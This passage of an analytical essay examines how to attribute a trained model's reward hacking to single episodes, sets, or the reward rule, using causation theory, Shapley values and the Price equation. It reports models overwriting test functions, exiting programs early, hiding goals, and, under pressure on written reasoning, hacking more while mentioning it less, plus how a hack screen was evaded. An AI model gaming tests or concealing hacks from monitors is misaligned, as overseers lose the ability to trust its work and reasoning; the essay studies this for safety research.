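A large data-shift term does not mean the model intended to preserve its behavior. In the shortcut example, close to half of the first episode's effect came through the data, although the policy had only one parameter and could not plan. To investigate intention, researchers need other evidence, such as whether the model acts differently when it believes training will use the episode. The Anthropic model's reasoning about hiding its goals is evidence of this kind, but it does not indicate the size of the data route.

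### Who answers for a tampered or misgraded episode?

Suppose someone tampered with the grader, or a mistake gave a bad answer a high reward. It then matters whether the disposition would probably have appeared without that error. The fresh-rollout effect can help answer this if the developer corrects the episode's grade instead of giving the episode zero weight, which would also remove whatever the model would have learned from it with a correct grade.

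In the driving example from Irfan and colleagues, one experience of leaving the road shifted the agent's preference by 7.63, and the penalty accounted for 5.66 of that. If the penalty had been a mistake, only the 5.66 would have been due to the mistake.

We also have to decide what the correct grade would have been. Suppose the rewarded answer in the earlier group of four, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, was an exploit. The wrong grade raised the probability of the exploit by 0.09 if a sound grader would have given it 0, and by 0.16 if a sound grader would have penalized it with −1. We can't determine from the log which of these graders the developer should have built.

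A training signal can be harmful even when the reward is correct and nobody has tampered with anything. Hu and colleagues found that the records that most harmed learning had inaccurate advantages, often with the wrong sign. In a small navigation task, some poor actions received high positive advantages. PPO's critic helps compute advantages, so errors in its estimates can lead the learner to credit a bad action.

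In other cases, several people contribute. In Nautiyal's experiment, the supervised training taught the nonsense reply before the extra rewards reinforced it. If different people had run these two stages, we could estimate how much the rewards added, but we could not determine from that estimate whether the person who ran the first stage should have anticipated the second.

Blame depends on these causal facts, but also on what people knew, what they could have checked and what they had a duty to prevent. The Anthropic researchers chose hackable tasks on purpose to study the consequences. A company that overlooked the same flaws could end up with the same model and the same causal effects, but we would judge its conduct differently. Someone who secretly changed a reward would have done something wrong even if the model would have learned to hack anyway.

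### Should one definition take priority?

Rege calls the fresh-rollout target canonical for attribution to a single occurrence in adaptive learning because it fixes the episode in question but lets its consequences unfold.

This argument is strong when the question is about one model and one past episode. Rege does not claim that every attribution method should have the same target, and treats some local methods as approximations whose errors one can try to bound.

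Researchers who build practical methods have good reasons to choose other definitions. Hu and colleagues reject methods based on retraining because they require too much computation for online learning. Liu and colleagues leave out the sampling term when they filter data, since it added computation with little apparent benefit in most of their tests. Even without that term, their method increased the time per round by between 62 and 128 percent in six control tasks, although faster learning often made up for the extra time.

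These choices are sensible for improving the next few updates. But a local score does not show where a disposition came from, even if it takes little compute and gives stable results.

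## What can be said when no single episode made the difference?

Suppose the grader in the shortcut example rewards only the shortcut, perhaps because the task is too hard for the policy to solve honestly. An honest attempt gets no reward and causes no update, while a shortcut still raises the log-odds by 2(1 − p). The policy starts at p = 0.2 and takes the shortcut in its first episode, which raises p to 0.553. Training then continues for n more attempts.

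We count the model as having the disposition once p is above 0.5. One shortcut raises p past that point, and nothing in this example lowers it. If the first episode gets zero weight, p stays at 0.2 until the next shortcut, so the chance that the model still lacks the disposition after n attempts is 0.8ⁿ. This is also the first episode's influence on the chance of having the disposition.

| Further attempts | Influence on the chance of having the disposition | Influence on the average final p |
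|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.397 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.305 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.139 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.025 |

Both columns show fresh-rollout effects, averaged over later draws. The same episode looks decisive or irrelevant depending on when training stops. Describing its effect as a delay is less sensitive to the stopping point. At p = 0.2, the altered run takes five attempts on average to reach its first shortcut, and from then on it follows the same process as the original. So removing the episode postpones the disposition by about five attempts and almost never prevents it.

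Whether the first discovery of an exploit made the difference depends on how likely the policy was to find it later anyway. If a run has 25,600 episodes left and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the exploit, the policy has only an 8 percent chance of missing it. If the chance per episode is 1 in a million, the policy has a 97 percent chance of missing it, so the first discovery very likely did make the difference.

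These figures assume that the chance stays constant until the discovery. When honest answers also earn rewards, training may make the exploit rarer. The probability of never finding it is

$$\prod_t (1-p_t)$$

which stays above zero, however long training lasts, if the sum of all the p_t is finite and none of them is 1. For example, if p starts at 0.01 and shrinks by 1 percent with every attempt, the sum is 1, and about 37 percent of runs never find the exploit.

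Wong and colleagues tested whether making their coding problems easier prevented reward hacking or only delayed it. Without any monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easy ones, and hacking on the easy problems started about 70 training steps later. When they doubled training from 400 to 800 steps, hacking rates hardly changed, so the easier problems seem to have prevented hacking in some runs. A study that removes an episode could also extend its reruns to see whether the difference from the original run disappears.

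### Redundant causes and causes in reserve

Removing one cause can leave the outcome unchanged for two reasons. In *overdetermination*, several causes acted, and each was enough to produce the outcome. In *preemption*, one cause acted, but another would have produced the outcome if the first had not acted.

A log with 19 shortcuts is a case of overdetermination, since training on any one of them would have raised p above 0.5. Preemption can occur when the grader has two flaws. Suppose the coding model first overwrites the test function in round 3 and soon does so nearly every time, so it never tries making the program exit early. Without that first exploit, it would never have overwritten the test function, but it would have started making the program exit early in round 9.

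A developer can count redundant exploits in the log, but the exit trick doesn't appear there, so only fresh rollouts can reveal this backup. A replay without any of the overwriting exploits would produce a model that doesn't cheat, which might wrongly suggest that fixing that one flaw would have been enough.

### What would count as a cause?

Lawyers have an old version of this problem, in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the *but-for test*, an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so neither fire counts as a cause.

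In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a weaker requirement, under which an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition tests whether the outcome depends on the event while some other facts are held fixed. Earlier versions of the definition allow those facts to be set, within limits, to values they did not actually have. Halpern's 2015 revision allows only actual values, but it also lets several events form a cause together.

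| Account | One of 19 logged shortcuts, each enough | First overwriting exploit, with the exit trick in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause of the cheating |
| Wright | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, earlier versions | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern's revision | Part of a cause made up of all 19 | Cause |

In the right-hand column, the overwriting exploit counts as a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition because the model never tried the exit trick. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the exploit, the model stays honest. Under Wright's test, the exit trick cannot complete a sufficient set because it never happened.

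The fresh-rollout effect is close to a but-for test, while a replay resembles the definitions of causation that hold other facts fixed. This comparison is an inference and a loose one, because a replay holds all the later episodes fixed, whereas Halpern and Pearl let us choose which facts to hold fixed.

These accounts fit our ordinary sense that the exploit caused the cheating, but they don't measure how large its effect was. Under Wright's test, each of several hundred redundant exploits is a cause, which may help us assign blame but doesn't help us choose what to remove. The results also depend on the threshold we set for having the disposition. If p must exceed 0.9 instead of 0.5, it takes six shortcuts to reach the threshold. Under Halpern's revision, any 14 of the 19 shortcuts then form a cause, because removing them leaves only five. There are 11,628 such sets, and the definition doesn't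 favor any of them.

### Removing a whole set

If removing single episodes changes little, a developer can remove many together and measure their combined effect. In the example above, a policy that keeps its first shortcut takes the shortcut again in about 18 of 20 further attempts. The log then holds 19 shortcuts, and p ends at 0.974. If one shortcut is removed and the log is replayed, p ends at 0.972, an effect of 0.0015. The 19 single effects add up to 0.028, but removing all 19 shortcuts together leaves p at 0.2, an effect of 0.774.

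Adding up the single effects therefore misses 96 percent of the joint effect. Predicting the effect of removing a set by summing individual scores, as the linear datamodeling score does, assumes that the episodes don't interact, but redundant episodes interact strongly.

Meeus and colleagues measured this dilution in fixed data. For 100 of the questions in their training set, they included the original answer and four copies, each with one word fragment replaced by a random one. They measured how much training on a record lowered the model's loss on that same record.

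| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the record on itself | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the training answer (BLEU) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Judged by its own influence, a record with near-duplicates seems to matter about a third as much as a unique one, but the models reproduced the answers in near-duplicated records far more closely. Each model trained on a random half of the records, so it saw on average only two of the other four versions. If every run had included every version, each record's influence would probably have been even smaller.

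The ratio in the middle row could serve as a warning sign. A ratio near 1 means that another record has almost the same influence, so a low individual influence is not reassuring. When Meeus and colleagues looked for low ratios in a set of ordinary photographs, they found pairs of near-identical images. In one pair, an image had an influence of 0.6680 on its own prediction, and the other image had an influence of 0.6681 on that prediction. Online learning naturally produces such groups, since a policy that has learned an exploit generates many versions of it.

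Removing a set works differently when the learner collects its own data. If we remove all 19 shortcuts and let the policy continue, it takes new ones. We have to apply a standing rule to episodes as they arrive, and the removal's success depends on how well that rule describes the set.

The screening experiment by Wong and colleagues, in which 4 of 10 runs still ended in hacking, shows how a rule can fail even when it makes no mistakes. Their implementation deletes screened answers before it computes advantages, so those answers cannot have caused the hacking by lowering their siblings' advantages. The rule failed because it counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the test function and did not also solve the problem. Answers that did both stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. Failed attempts at overwriting also stayed, although they earned less. In one run that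 Wong and colleagues examined closely, these two groups came to make up most of the unscreened answers. Training therefore continued to teach the model to overwrite tests.

Filtering can also happen before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to hack from examples in its supervised fine-tuning data. Filtering the hacks out of that data kept later hacking below 20 percent and preserved performance on the real task, as did penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning. The filter must recognize hacks reliably, but it runs only once, on a fixed dataset, so the policy cannot generate new hacks to replace the removed ones until online training begins.

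A filter could instead judge each experience by its forecast effect. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes two ways this went wrong in early trials. At first, the method trained a copy of the policy on the suspect experience and compared it with the current policy. Sometimes the copy behaved better only because it had trained for longer, so the filter accepted a harmful experience. A fair comparison needs a second copy that trains for just as long without the experience. The other failure came from forecasting only a few steps ahead. A policy that didn't hack the reward sometimes had to go through low-reward steps first, so the hacking policy scored higher until the researchers lengthened the forecast.

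### Sharing the credit

Instead of asking what one removal would do, we can divide the whole effect among the episodes. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the contributors one at a time in every possible order and credits each with the average change it makes. If N is the set of n episodes and v(S) is the behavior after training on the subset S, the share of episode i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

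The shares always add up to the total effect, and interchangeable episodes get equal shares. In the replay with 19 shortcuts, each shortcut gets 0.774/19 ≈ 0.041, about 28 times the effect of removing it alone. This solves the problem of causes that seem to have almost no effect because there are many of them.

It works best when v(S) is easy to measure. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides the gains from reinforcement learning among four roles in a search agent, such as deciding whether to keep searching and extracting the final answer. The trained agent plays some of the roles and the untrained model plays the rest, so all 16 combinations can run without retraining. On one question, the answer is correct in exactly the eight combinations in which the trained agent extracts it, so that role gets all the credit. On another, the answer is correct in four of the eight combinations in which the trained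 agent decides whether to keep searching and in none of the eight in which the untrained model does, so better search decisions were necessary but not enough.

*CO-GRAFT* also reports the interaction between pairs of roles, defined as their joint gain minus the sum of their separate gains. By the same formula, the first two shortcuts in the example have an interaction of 0.552 − 2 × 0.353 = −0.155. The negative sign means that their effects partly overlap.

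Episodes are harder to handle than roles because v(S) is undefined until we decide what later data each subset would have produced. Suppose the run stops after two shortcuts, with p at 0.752. The total effect is 0.552, and the split depends on the rule:

| Rule for later data | Share of the first shortcut | Share of the second shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first, train on the recorded second attempt | 0.276 | 0.276 |
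| Without the first, let the learner make its own second attempt | 0.417 | 0.135 |
| Add episodes only in the order they happened | 0.353 | 0.198 |

In the middle row, a learner that skips the first shortcut has only a 0.2 chance of taking one on its next attempt. The second shortcut is worth little without the first, and the first gets credit for making the second likely. But the second contributor in that row is whatever the learner does on its second attempt, instead of the recorded episode.

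The bottom row shows how far each update moved the policy in the real run. Wang, Mittal and colleagues use a similar sum in their single-run method, although they average over orders within each batch. This approach needs no reruns, but it gives the first shortcut no credit for leading to the second.

Computing shares also takes a lot of computation. With 19 shortcuts there are 524,288 subsets, and under the middle rule each would need several training runs to average out chance. Sampling only some of the orders reduces the number of runs, but still leaves too many to be practical for a language model. A share also doesn't predict how much p would fall if a developer deleted an exploit. An exploit can have a share of 0.041 even though deleting it would lower p by only 0.0015.

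### Kinds of episodes and the rule that rewards them

If it makes no difference which exploit came first, it may be better to explain the disposition by the kind of episode that training reinforced. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability. For a trait that we can read off the answer itself, the change in its average level T is

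$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The new average of s is the old average of ωs. Because ω always averages 1, subtracting the old average of s leaves the covariance of ω and s. In the shortcut example, the first update multiplies the probability of the shortcut by 2.77 and that of the honest answer by 0.56. The covariance is 0.353, exactly the rise in p.

A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to occur in rewarded answers. Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints from a user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10 to 90 percent, and measured whether a wrong hint pulled the model toward the suggested answer. Across three seeds per setting, the sum of the covariances over training closely matched the measured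 change in the model's tendency to follow wrong hints.

The equation is an identity, so the experiment tests only how accurate the sampling is. The experiment also doesn't show why training favored the answers it did. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses that question with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

The reward rule itself is often the most useful cause to cite. If the grader in the example had never rewarded shortcuts, p would have stayed at 0.2. After 20 further attempts, the rule's effect on the average final p is 0.77, compared with 0.025 for the first shortcut. The rule's effect also grows with the length of training, while the first shortcut's effect eventually fades.

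Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analyzed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent of all hacks.

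If the 26 percent applies to the hacks themselves, 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, with silent ones rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61 percent would then reflect a change in wording, and the pressure would have made hacking harder to see without reducing it.

No single episode is a plausible cause here. The pressure came from the training setup, so if one answer had been removed, the others would still have had the same effect. Google identified the cause by comparing this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. One small run of each kind cannot rule out chance, but the comparison tests whether the setup caused the change, which searching the log for an influential episode would not have done.

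Researchers can also assess a rule before training produces any episodes. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes a way to predict, from the rewards alone, which rewards will make a model's written reasoning less informative. In a task that required tracking coin flips, a length penalty conflicted with writing out each step, and the model began using abbreviations that readers could not interpret with confidence.

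Blaming the rule has problems too. Without any reward, the policy would not have learned anything, so the rule is a but-for cause of almost everything that training changed. The claim becomes informative only when we name the alternative rule, as in Google's comparison, where the alternative hid the reasoning from the grader. A developer who needs to clean an existing log also has to decide which episodes to delete, and knowing the faulty rule settles that only if the developer can find every episode it affected.
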